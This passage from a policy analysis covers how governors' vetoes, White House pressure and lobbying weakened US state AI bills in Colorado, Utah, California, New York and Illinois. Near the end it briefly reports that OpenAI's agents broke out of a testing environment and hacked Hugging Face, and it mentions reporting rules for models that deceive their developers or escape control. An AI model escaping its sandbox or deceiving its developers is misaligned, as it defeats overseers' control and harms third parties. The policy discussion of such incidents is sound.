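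The decision may also have covered a gap in the new law. Read literally, SB 26-189 does not repeal the 2024 rules until January 1, 2027, so they would be in force for six months from June 30, 2026. EPIC, however, describes the act as a further delay, and the gap would have made little practical difference without enforcement.

### Why each side accepted the deal

The bill spared businesses the duties they had found most burdensome and gave them a clearer rule on liability. When Polis signed it alongside another bill on reviewing state regulations, he said he was "lowering the cost of doing business," according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026).

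Rodriguez had personal reasons to settle. Term limits barred him from running again, so another sponsor would have had to take up the work if the talks had failed. He described the new law as one that "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with." He had also come to see his first law differently, telling CBS News that it "was pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

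EPIC objects that the new law removes the duty of care and the requirements for risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, and that it exempts many industries likely to use AI for important decisions. EPIC also criticizes the law for not giving people a right to sue, though the 2024 law didn't either. People can still sue under older discrimination laws, but they may struggle to prove that a system is biased if its owner has never had to test it.

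Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian who was looking for a third career at 60, told a Senate committee that she couldn't get an interview for scientific writing jobs. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her because she had too much experience and an unusual range of degrees. She called the new bill "not ideal" but thought it would have helped her, The Sum & Substance reported. Under the new law, an employer would have to tell her that AI had played a part in her rejection, and she could ask for a person to reconsider it. But the employer would not have to check whether its software was rejecting other older applicants.

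## The president's leverage over Congress and the states

A president can veto a bill from Congress but not one from a state legislature. To stop a state AI bill, the White House needs other means, such as lawsuits, conditions on federal money and appeals to legislators of the president's party. President Trump's administration has used or threatened all three since December 2025. It has mostly lobbied Congress, and its formal statements on the defense bills of 2025 and 2026 contain no veto threat.

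### Written threats against a cybersecurity bill

In April 2012 the House was preparing to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, or CISPA, which would have let companies and the government share more information about cyberattacks. The Obama White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* on the bill supported that aim but objected that companies could share personal information without having to minimize or protect it. It also objected that companies would be immune from lawsuits over actions they based on shared information, even if those actions broke federal criminal law or cost lives. The administration wanted a civilian agency, the Department of Homeland Security, to have the central role in domestic cybersecurity, and it criticized the bill for treating that work as an intelligence activity. Its other objection was that the bill set no minimum security standards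 for the country's most vital infrastructure.

The statement ended with the milder of the two usual veto threats, that Obama's senior advisors "would recommend that he veto the bill." The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that day that members of the House Rules Committee had discussed how much stronger "will veto" would have been.

The House passed CISPA anyway, but the Democratic-controlled Senate never voted on it. The sponsors introduced a revised bill in 2013. The administration said it "recognizes and appreciates" the changes but repeated its veto threat, Eggerton reported in *OMB Would Advise President to Veto CISPA*. This time it specifically demanded that companies be required to remove irrelevant personal information before sharing data with the government or each other, according to Hunton's *Obama Administration Threatens to Veto CISPA*. The House passed that bill too, and it also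 died in the Senate.

In December 2015 Obama signed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It requires companies to remove information they know is personal and unrelated to a threat, and it puts the Department of Homeland Security at the center of the information-sharing system. Companies are immune from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow the law's rules, a narrower immunity than in the 2012 bill. But the law includes an antitrust exemption that Obama's officials had opposed and lacks the minimum security standards they had wanted.

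The veto threats probably deserve only part of the credit for these changes. The Senate had its own objections to CISPA, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in June 2013 increased concern about privacy. But the administration had explained its objections in detail and wanted a law on the subject, which gave the sponsors a guide to redrafting and a reason to try. A count like the Congressional Research Service's would include the two threatened bills that failed but not these changes.

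### The defense bill that became law over a veto

In December 2020, Trump threatened much more bluntly to veto the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, unless it repealed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. He tweeted that he would "unequivocally VETO" the bill otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens to Veto Defense Bill Without Tech Shield Changes*. Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Legislators often attach other measures to the defense bill because Congress passes it every year.

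Congress left Section 230 unchanged and passed the bill with more than two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Trump vetoed it on December 23. In the White House's *Presidential Veto Message to the House of Representatives for H.R. 6395* (2020), he also complained of provisions that failed to respect "our military's history" and called the bill a "gift" to China and Russia.

Senator Jim Inhofe, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee and a close ally of Trump, opposed the veto. According to Defense One (2020), he noted that the defense bill had become law 59 years in a row and said that repealing Section 230 belonged in other legislation. Trump had vetoed eight other bills without losing an override vote, according to JURIST's *Trump cites failure to roll back tech company immunity* (2020). This time the House voted 322 to 87 to override him, and the Senate voted 81 to 13.

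Trump's threat was public and absolute, like the pledges in Ingberman and Yao's model, and he carried it out. But more than two thirds of those voting in each chamber chose to override his veto rather than lose the bill. He also had less than a month left in office, which gave Republicans less reason to fear him.

Trump's demand was a poor fit for a veto because he wanted to add a provision to the law, whereas Obama had wanted to keep certain provisions out, which a veto would have done. Section 230 would have stayed in force whether Trump signed the bill or successfully vetoed it, so a veto could only deprive Congress of the defense bill.

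### Chip exports and the defense bills

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, tried to use the defense bill to pass the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required companies such as Nvidia to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee included the text in an amendment to the bill, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

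The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) on the Senate's defense bill, dated September 9, raised dozens of objections, on subjects from Ukraine aid to the retirement of old aircraft. It did not mention chip exports or threaten a veto. That may mean little, because the statement covered the committee's bill and the GAIN AI Act was in a separate amendment.

The White House also lobbied against the act. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop it. By November the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined the effort, and officials were calling legislators, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose the act. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which drew on four unnamed sources, described the act's chances as now "slim to none." In early December negotiators from the two chambers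 left it out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

The White House therefore got its way through lobbying, without a public veto threat. As with the riders Hassell and Kernell studied, Congress could drop the provision and keep the rest of the bill. The White House had to persuade only the few people settling the final text. A threat to veto the whole bill over chip exports might also have been hard to believe, since Trump wanted much of what was in it.

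Nvidia was lobbying for the same result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the Capitol on December 3, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. But the industry was divided. Axios reported that Amazon and Microsoft had welcomed changes to the act. The White House and Nvidia were both pressing legislators, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Congress tried again with the defense bill for 2027. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act after Trump approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. The act would give two congressional committees 30 days to review and potentially block export licenses, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Sacks opposed this bill as well.

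In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks announced that the Senate's defense bill would include the AI OVERWATCH Act. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from his office, describes the act as writing Trump's own export restrictions into law. That description makes the act harder for Trump to reject, but it leaves out a disagreement. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), both parties had long agreed on keeping the best AI chips from China, and the Trump administration broke with that consensus.

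The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (July 21, 2026) covered the House's version of the bill. It did not mention chip exports, but it opposed section 1524, which would set requirements for the military's policy on autonomous weapons. The section calls for ways of measuring qualities such as the degree of "human involvement," which the administration said were hard to define. It also calls for similar limits on AI that helps commanders make decisions. The administration feared that these requirements would discourage innovation and delay new weapons.

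The administration stated this objection without threatening a veto, and the objection was fairly mild. In the same document, the administration "strongly opposes" a ban on buying warships from foreign shipyards but only "opposes" the section on AI. A sponsor could try to address the complaint about vague wording by defining human involvement more precisely, but that would not resolve the complaint about delay.

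By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but Cooper and Burke (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026) still had to compare it with a Senate committee's version.

Legislators also struggled to tell what the administration's chip policy was. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Their sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that the treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick over the delay, and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. If the account is right, an objection from one White House adviser is weak evidence of what Trump would veto. A stricter export law might also change little unless the Commerce Department enforced it.

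### Federal preemption of state AI laws

The White House wanted Congress to act on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, so a veto was of little use. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders looked for another way to pass such a ban in November and considered using the defense bill.

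On December 2 Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption of state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) reports that Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill despite "intense pressure from the White House."

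Within a few days, the White House kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill but failed to get preemption into it. The two measures had different supporters and opponents, so the comparison isn't exact. But a provision needs broad agreement to get into the final text, so a few determined opponents can often block it.

Trump did not repeat his 2020 veto threat. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025), dated December 9, strongly supported the final defense bill, which did not include preemption, and said that Trump "would sign it into law."

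In March 2026 the administration published a policy framework that urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with its approach. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption. Their draft would also have put existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and prominent members of both parties soon criticized it. By mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

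The bargaining models suggest that state laws give supporters of federal regulation some leverage. Suppose the White House wants AI rules at 20 on the earlier scale. If the states had no AI laws, it would accept a federal law no stricter than 40. If state laws together amount to rules at 60, it should accept a federal replacement as strict as 60. The more the White House dislikes state laws, the more it should be willing to concede to preempt them. But this leverage disappears if the administration can weaken state laws without Congress.

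### The executive order of December 2025

Trump tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order on December 11, 2025, two days after the White House said he would sign the defense bill. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome," and the Commerce Department to list problematic laws. It also threatened to restrict money from a broadband program and other grants to states with such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state.

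An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, and the law normally stays in force until a judge blocks it. A governor's veto is a much stronger threat because it stops a bill at once, without a judge's approval. Cutting federal grants could hurt a state sooner than a lawsuit would, but the state could challenge the cuts in court.

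The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Sponsors could therefore avoid a conflict by writing bills about children and chatbots instead of bills that impose general duties on AI developers. Many states passed such bills in 2026, but parents and voters were also asking for them, so the order may not have influenced the sponsors' choice.

ABC News reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. But the Justice Department had moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, so the threat of legal action was credible.

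### Utah's HB 286

The clearest case of White House pressure on a state bill came in Utah, which Republicans control. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill would also have imposed civil penalties on companies that failed to comply and protected employees who reported safety concerns, according to KUER (2026).

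On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo. In *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." Axios, which obtained the memo, called it a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states (*Scoop*, 2026).

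The House debated the bill a few days later. Fiefia told members about a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that Majority Leader Casey Snider, also a Republican, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. Snider did for the White House what Connecticut's speaker had done for Governor Lamont. Fiefia blamed the memo, and the timing supports his account, although House leaders may have had their own doubts about the bill.

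The memo called Fiefia's bill "unfixable," which ruled out a compromise, and gave no reasons that a revision could address. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked. By contrast, Obama's officials had listed their objections to CISPA, so its sponsors could revise the bill to meet them.

HB 286 would have required child protection plans, but the exception for child safety didn't save it. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*, so the administration may have objected mainly to HB 286's safety plans for frontier models. California and New York already required such plans, so the bill might have added little to the largest companies' costs. But a similar law in a Republican state would have made it harder to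 dismiss these rules as a Democratic project.

On March 3, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states and pointing to exceptions in his own order, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). By then the memo had already stopped Fiefia's bill.

### State bills that became law anyway

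The administration had less influence in states that Democrats control:

| State bill | Federal pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Memo to legislative leaders | Set aside without a final vote |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit | Replaced by a weaker law, whose main terms a state working group had proposed before the suit |
| New York RAISE Act | General threat in the executive order | Signed eight days after the order, then amended on terms agreed with Governor Hochul |
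| Connecticut Senate Bill 5 | General threat in the executive order | Signed in May 2026 |
| Illinois bill on frontier developers | General threat in the executive order | Passed almost unanimously and became law |

The Illinois bill drew on laws in California and New York but went further. Like those laws, it requires developers of the most advanced models to plan how to prevent catastrophes. It also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they follow their own policies, the kind of rule that California's legislature had cut from SB 53. Asked about Trump's threat, the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Republicans in the legislature also supported the bill.

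State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. The count doesn't show whether sponsors softened their bills in advance to avoid a lawsuit. But the story attributes the retreat from broad AI bills to governors who vetoed or derailed them, and that retreat began well before Trump's order.

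In a Democratic state, defying Trump may even help a legislator. But Fiefia and his colleagues had to consider how opposing a president of their own party would hurt them politically, much as Democrats in Albany or Sacramento do before voting to override a Democratic governor.

### Guardrails and regulation in the fall of 2026

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An accord can draw an issue away from Congress, as a governor's working group can draw one away from a state legislature. The accord may also give members of Congress who are reluctant to regulate a reason to wait.

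Trump then sounded more open to rules. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

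The two statements are compatible if Trump would accept light rules and reject strict ones, but he did not say how he would distinguish them. A member of Congress who wanted to require safety plans or audits could quote the first remark, and an opponent could quote the second.

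## What else weakens AI bills, and whether weaker is worse

State AI bills are also weakened for reasons other than federal pressure and governors' vetoes. Companies lobby legislators directly, lawyers warn that a rule may not survive in court, and sponsors make concessions to win votes or change their minds about their first drafts. A bill weakened after a veto threat may have been weakened for any of these reasons, or for several at once.

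### What each explanation predicts

| Cause | When the cuts come | What goes | If the governor wants the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto, or fear of one | After the governor's views become known, sometimes after both chambers have voted | Whatever the governor opposes | Few or no cuts |
| Lobbying of legislators | During committee work and before floor votes | The rules that influential companies like least | The same cuts |
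| Need for votes | Just before a close vote | Whatever wavering legislators oppose | The same cuts |
| Legal doubts | After a lawsuit or a warning from lawyers | The rules most open to challenge, such as those that affect speech | The same cuts |
| Federal pressure | After a federal order, memo or lawsuit | The rules that federal officials single out | The same cuts, unless defying Washington is popular |
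| The sponsor's second thoughts | At any time, often after experts or agencies comment | Rules that look unworkable, sometimes with better ones in their place | The same changes |

The timing of changes can be misleading on its own, because a sponsor who expects a veto may weaken the bill while it is still in committee. The last column is a better test, since a sympathetic governor would make a large difference only under the first explanation.

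New York's RAISE Act fits the first row best. Both chambers had already passed it, so its sponsors didn't need votes, and Governor Hochul's office supplied the new text. Connecticut's 2025 cuts fit two rows because Senator Maroney both feared a veto and wanted Republican support.

It is harder to tell what weakened California's SB 53. In July 2025, the bill still required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, which described the audits as a way to carry out the recommendations of Governor Newsom's own working group. The bill no longer required them by the final votes in September.

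Tech lobbyists were busy at the Capitol in the last weeks before those votes, which fits the second row, but private requests from Newsom's staff would have left the same evidence. The San Francisco Public Press reported that even Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence it. The outlet asked for documents on Senator Wiener's contacts with the industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release any, so the public can't tell who asked for which cut.

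### One kind of bill, three governors

Legislators in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia passed similar bills on algorithmic discrimination through at least one chamber. Governor Lamont blocked Connecticut's, Governor Polis signed Colorado's, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's HB 2094 on March 24, 2025.

Virginia's HB 2094 would have made developers disclose the risks and limits of AI systems used for important decisions in fields such as education, employment and health care, and try to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems would have had to have a risk management plan or follow a framework with industry support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025 (Baker Botts, *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*, 2025).

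Youngkin called the bill's framework "burdensome" and too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reports an estimate that complying would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Judging whether the bill was worth passing would also require an estimate of the harm it would have prevented.

Observers saw Virginia's HB 2094 as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025). Yet Youngkin vetoed it, while Polis signed the stricter Colorado bill, so which bill became law depended partly on who was governor.

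It had less effect on what lasted. None of the three bills produced a lasting duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's legislature voted to replace its law before the state had enforced it. This suggests a cause the states shared, such as business opposition. But all three governors had doubts about this kind of law, so the comparison doesn't include a governor who wanted one.

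Virginia also differed from the other two states in having a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit linked the veto to the Trump administration's opposition to new technology rules. But the veto came almost nine months before Trump's order against state AI laws, so it is better evidence of shared views within a party than of pressure from Washington. Youngkin could also rely on his own policy. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, pointed out that his Executive Order 30 of 2024 still applied AI standards to businesses that contract with state agencies.

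### Illinois, where the governor wanted the bill

On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The bill covers frontier developers, and its sponsors modeled it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. When Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

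If vetoes were the main reason for the limits of the California and New York laws, Illinois's law should be much stricter. It is stricter in one important way, since large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the three laws are otherwise nearly the same. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and Illinois's fines and 72-hour reporting deadline match New York's.

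Illinois even kept some wording that New York's sponsors had fought. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for developers to describe how they "approach" risks, the verb that New York's negotiators had replaced with "handle." The Illinois law doesn't require large developers to publish a safety plan until 2028, two years after California's law took effect.

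Illinois legislators had a stricter option. Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, had introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Didech):

| | HB 4705, as introduced | SB 315, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk | Large developers may not use or release them | No ban |
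| Safety plan | Must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if it works | Must describe how the developer approaches risk |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable after death or injury, or if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
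| Chatbots and children | Protection plans and incident reports | Not covered |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before she switched to SB 315. She said negotiations with interested groups had identified "recommendations and red lines," according to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. Moore mentions no veto threat, and neither chamber had voted on the stricter bill when SB 315 replaced it.

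Anthropic had supported the stricter bill, so the red lines did not come from the whole industry. OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Experts told Fortune (2026) that its approach to companies' liability for catastrophes was markedly weak. Both companies supported SB 315, and OpenAI said that matching laws in several states would help create a national standard.

So a frontier AI bill can lose its ban on unsafe releases and its requirement to report stolen weights early, even when the governor is willing to sign it. The veto alone can't explain the limits of these laws. But Illinois is an imperfect test, because its legislators copied laws whose limits came partly from Newsom and Hochul. The wish for uniform rules may have spread the effects of those governors' vetoes to a state where nobody had threatened one.

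Pritzker's administration also took part in the drafting. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency requested amendments in May, as did Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. The amendments delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability, but also added requirements. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, does not say who asked for which change.

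The audits are the best evidence that a sympathetic governor helps. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had failed to get them into either of the earlier laws. But more than Pritzker's support had changed, because two of the largest developers now backed a bill with audits. The trade group TechNet and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, still objected to the audits.

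### Lobbying the person who signs

Lobbying and veto threats partly overlap as explanations for why AI bills get weaker, because lobbyists often focus on the governor. After Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a conservative association of state legislators, wrote to Youngkin to oppose it. Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical," according to the news site Mission Local.

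In New York, Assembly Member Bores recalled thinking that the super PAC's campaign against him was also "a message to the governor," according to Fox News. Senator Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the RAISE Act's amendments.

The bargaining model shows why nobody can neatly separate the effect of lobbying from that of the veto threat. Suppose legislators want a law at 80 and the governor's ideal is 50. The governor would sign anything up to 100, so the legislature gets the law it wants. If lobbyists persuade the governor that 30 would be better, the governor will sign nothing above 60, and the legislature passes a bill at 60.

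The 20-point cut required both the governor's veto power and the lobbying that persuaded her. If either had been missing, there would have been no cut, so it makes no sense to ask whether the veto caused 5 of those points or 15.

If the governor had no veto power, New York would probably have kept the RAISE Act as it passed, because the industry had failed to stop it in the legislature. The outcome in Illinois would probably have changed little, since the stricter bill gave way before it could reach Pritzker.

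### Preventive duties or paperwork

Critics of these laws, such as the San Francisco Public Press, say legislators gave up rules that could prevent harm and kept ones that produce documents. The outlet also doubts the value of the remaining rule on models that deceive their developers. A company must report such deception only if it judges that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, which is hard to know in advance.

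Governors and trade groups answer that the original duties were vague, costly or both. Some early drafts did need work. Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that SB 1047 at first included "arguably extraneous provisions such as perjury penalties" and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected open models. Wiener had corrected much of this before Newsom vetoed the bill.

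Kohler and Klaus also point out that developers already have to take reasonable care under tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. On this view, leaving a duty of care out of SB 53 weakened the bill less than it seems. But tort suits usually come after someone has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state seek a court order against a company that refused to test an advanced model.

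A change repairs a rule if the new version does the same job more clearly or at lower cost. For example, Illinois Senate Republican Leader John Curran complained that nothing in the first version of the state's audit rule would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Legislators responded by requiring auditors to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, which fixed the vagueness while keeping the audit requirement.

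The rule on stolen weights fails this test. It is usually easier for a company to establish that its model was stolen than that the theft led to a death, and a short report costs little. Requiring an injury therefore does not make the rule clearer or much cheaper to follow, and it removes the early warning.

It is less clear that removing impact assessments for discrimination makes a bill worse. The assessments cost money every year, and a legislator could reasonably think that a small company with a simple tool should not have to pay for them. But Colorado's 2024 law already exempted most small companies, and its replacement has no cheaper requirement that companies look for bias in advance.

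Audits can also become a formality. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told Dougherty that Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could follow a poor plan exactly, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. TechNet, by contrast, worries that auditors will make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist. Kohler and Klaus think independent assessments could help such standards develop.

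### Whether a modest law is a base to build on

Some supporters of regulation accept that these laws are modest and defend them as a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the problem by making companies disclose how they manage risk, so that later laws can rest on better information. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the working group that first proposed this approach, so the report is partly a defense of his own advice. It still says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

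Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that weak AI laws could be a "springboard" to stronger ones or could lock in low standards for the long term. The bargaining models give some reason to fear the second outcome, because a weak law gives the governor a better outcome to fall back on after vetoing a stronger bill.

Incident reports could help settle the dispute, but little is public yet. California's emergency services office has opened a confidential portal where companies and the public can report incidents (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office will start publishing anonymized totals in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Illinois's first report is due by January 2029.

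If California reports no incidents, companies may have avoided serious accidents, or the definition of an incident may be too narrow to catch them. To tell which, an outsider would need to compare the reports with incidents that became known in other ways.

One such comparison is already possible, and it favors the critics. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener says Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A rule like the one in Didech's HB 4705 might have covered the incident if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

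The public learned about the hack anyway, and that changed the politics. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards." The company had opposed the law a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This somewhat supports the view that a modest law is a useful base, because OpenAI and Newsom had an existing law to amend. But the evidence that persuaded them came from an incident that the law did not require anyone to report.

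Enforcement would be another test. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and no public case appears to have been brought under it so far. A case against a company that ignored its own safety plan would show that the plans have practical force. A long absence of cases would be ambiguous in the same way as an absence of incident reports.

From 2028, Illinois's audits will provide another test of whether weaker bills are worse. Researchers will have to compare AI companies' safety plans and test results before and after the audits begin, rather than compare states. The same few companies release their models nationwide, so any changes they make because of an Illinois audit will probably protect Californians too. If auditors find serious lapses that the companies' own reports left out, the case for having cut audits from SB 53 will look weak.

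Later amendments are the most direct evidence on whether modest laws become stricter, and the evidence is mixed. California has moved toward stricter rules since it passed SB 53. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026. Since then, his administration has proposed baseline safety standards. Colorado, however, started with a strict law and weakened it.

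The difference may come from when companies had to comply. SB 53 had been in force for months when the hack exposed a gap in it, and the largest developers already had to publish safety plans. Companies covered by Colorado's law could still hope to avoid their duties altogether. But the two laws also cover different subjects, and Colorado had no comparable incident to strengthen the case for regulation, so two states aren't enough to establish the pattern.

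California will soon provide another case. Around December 1, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If the bill passes, Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign it.

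## Drafting AI bills that an executive will sign

Sponsors of new AI bills can learn from what happened to provisions in earlier bills. The table includes cuts that a governor insisted on and cuts that legislators made for other reasons, such as lobbying.

| Provision | Lost in | Survived or came back in |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Utah, where the bill never got a final vote | California, New York and Illinois |
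| Incident reports | California, New York and Illinois, for most dangers that have not yet hurt anyone | The same three states, mainly for incidents that have caused harm |
| Whistleblower protection | New York | California and Connecticut |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | New York and Illinois | Nowhere yet |
| Outside audits of frontier developers | California (SB 1047 and SB 53) and New York | Illinois, from 2028; California has a voluntary framework |
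| Ability to shut down a model | California (SB 1047) | The November 2026 proposals from Governor Newsom's administration |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia | Nowhere, though Connecticut gives employers a reason to take preventive steps |
| Notice of automated decisions | California (SB 7) | Connecticut and Colorado |
| Human involvement in decisions | California (SB 7) | California (SB 947) and, on appeal, Colorado |
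| Private right to sue | Most bills never included one | California and Connecticut, for children's use of chatbots |
| Perjury penalties | California (SB 1047, for developers) | California (SB 1119, for auditors) |

Disclosure rules usually survived, but rules that could keep a product off the market or make a company search its own systems for bias usually did not. Many of the exceptions protect children or workers, who have well-organized supporters. The table can't include provisions that sponsors were afraid to introduce, so it probably understates how much the prospect of a veto keeps out of bills.

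### A strong bill or a moderate one

Suppose a strong bill would bring 10 units of benefit if it became law but has a 30% chance of being signed, while a moderate bill would bring 6 units and has an 80% chance. The strong bill's expected benefit is 3 units and the moderate bill's is 4.8, so the strong bill would need more than a 48% chance of being signed to be the better choice.

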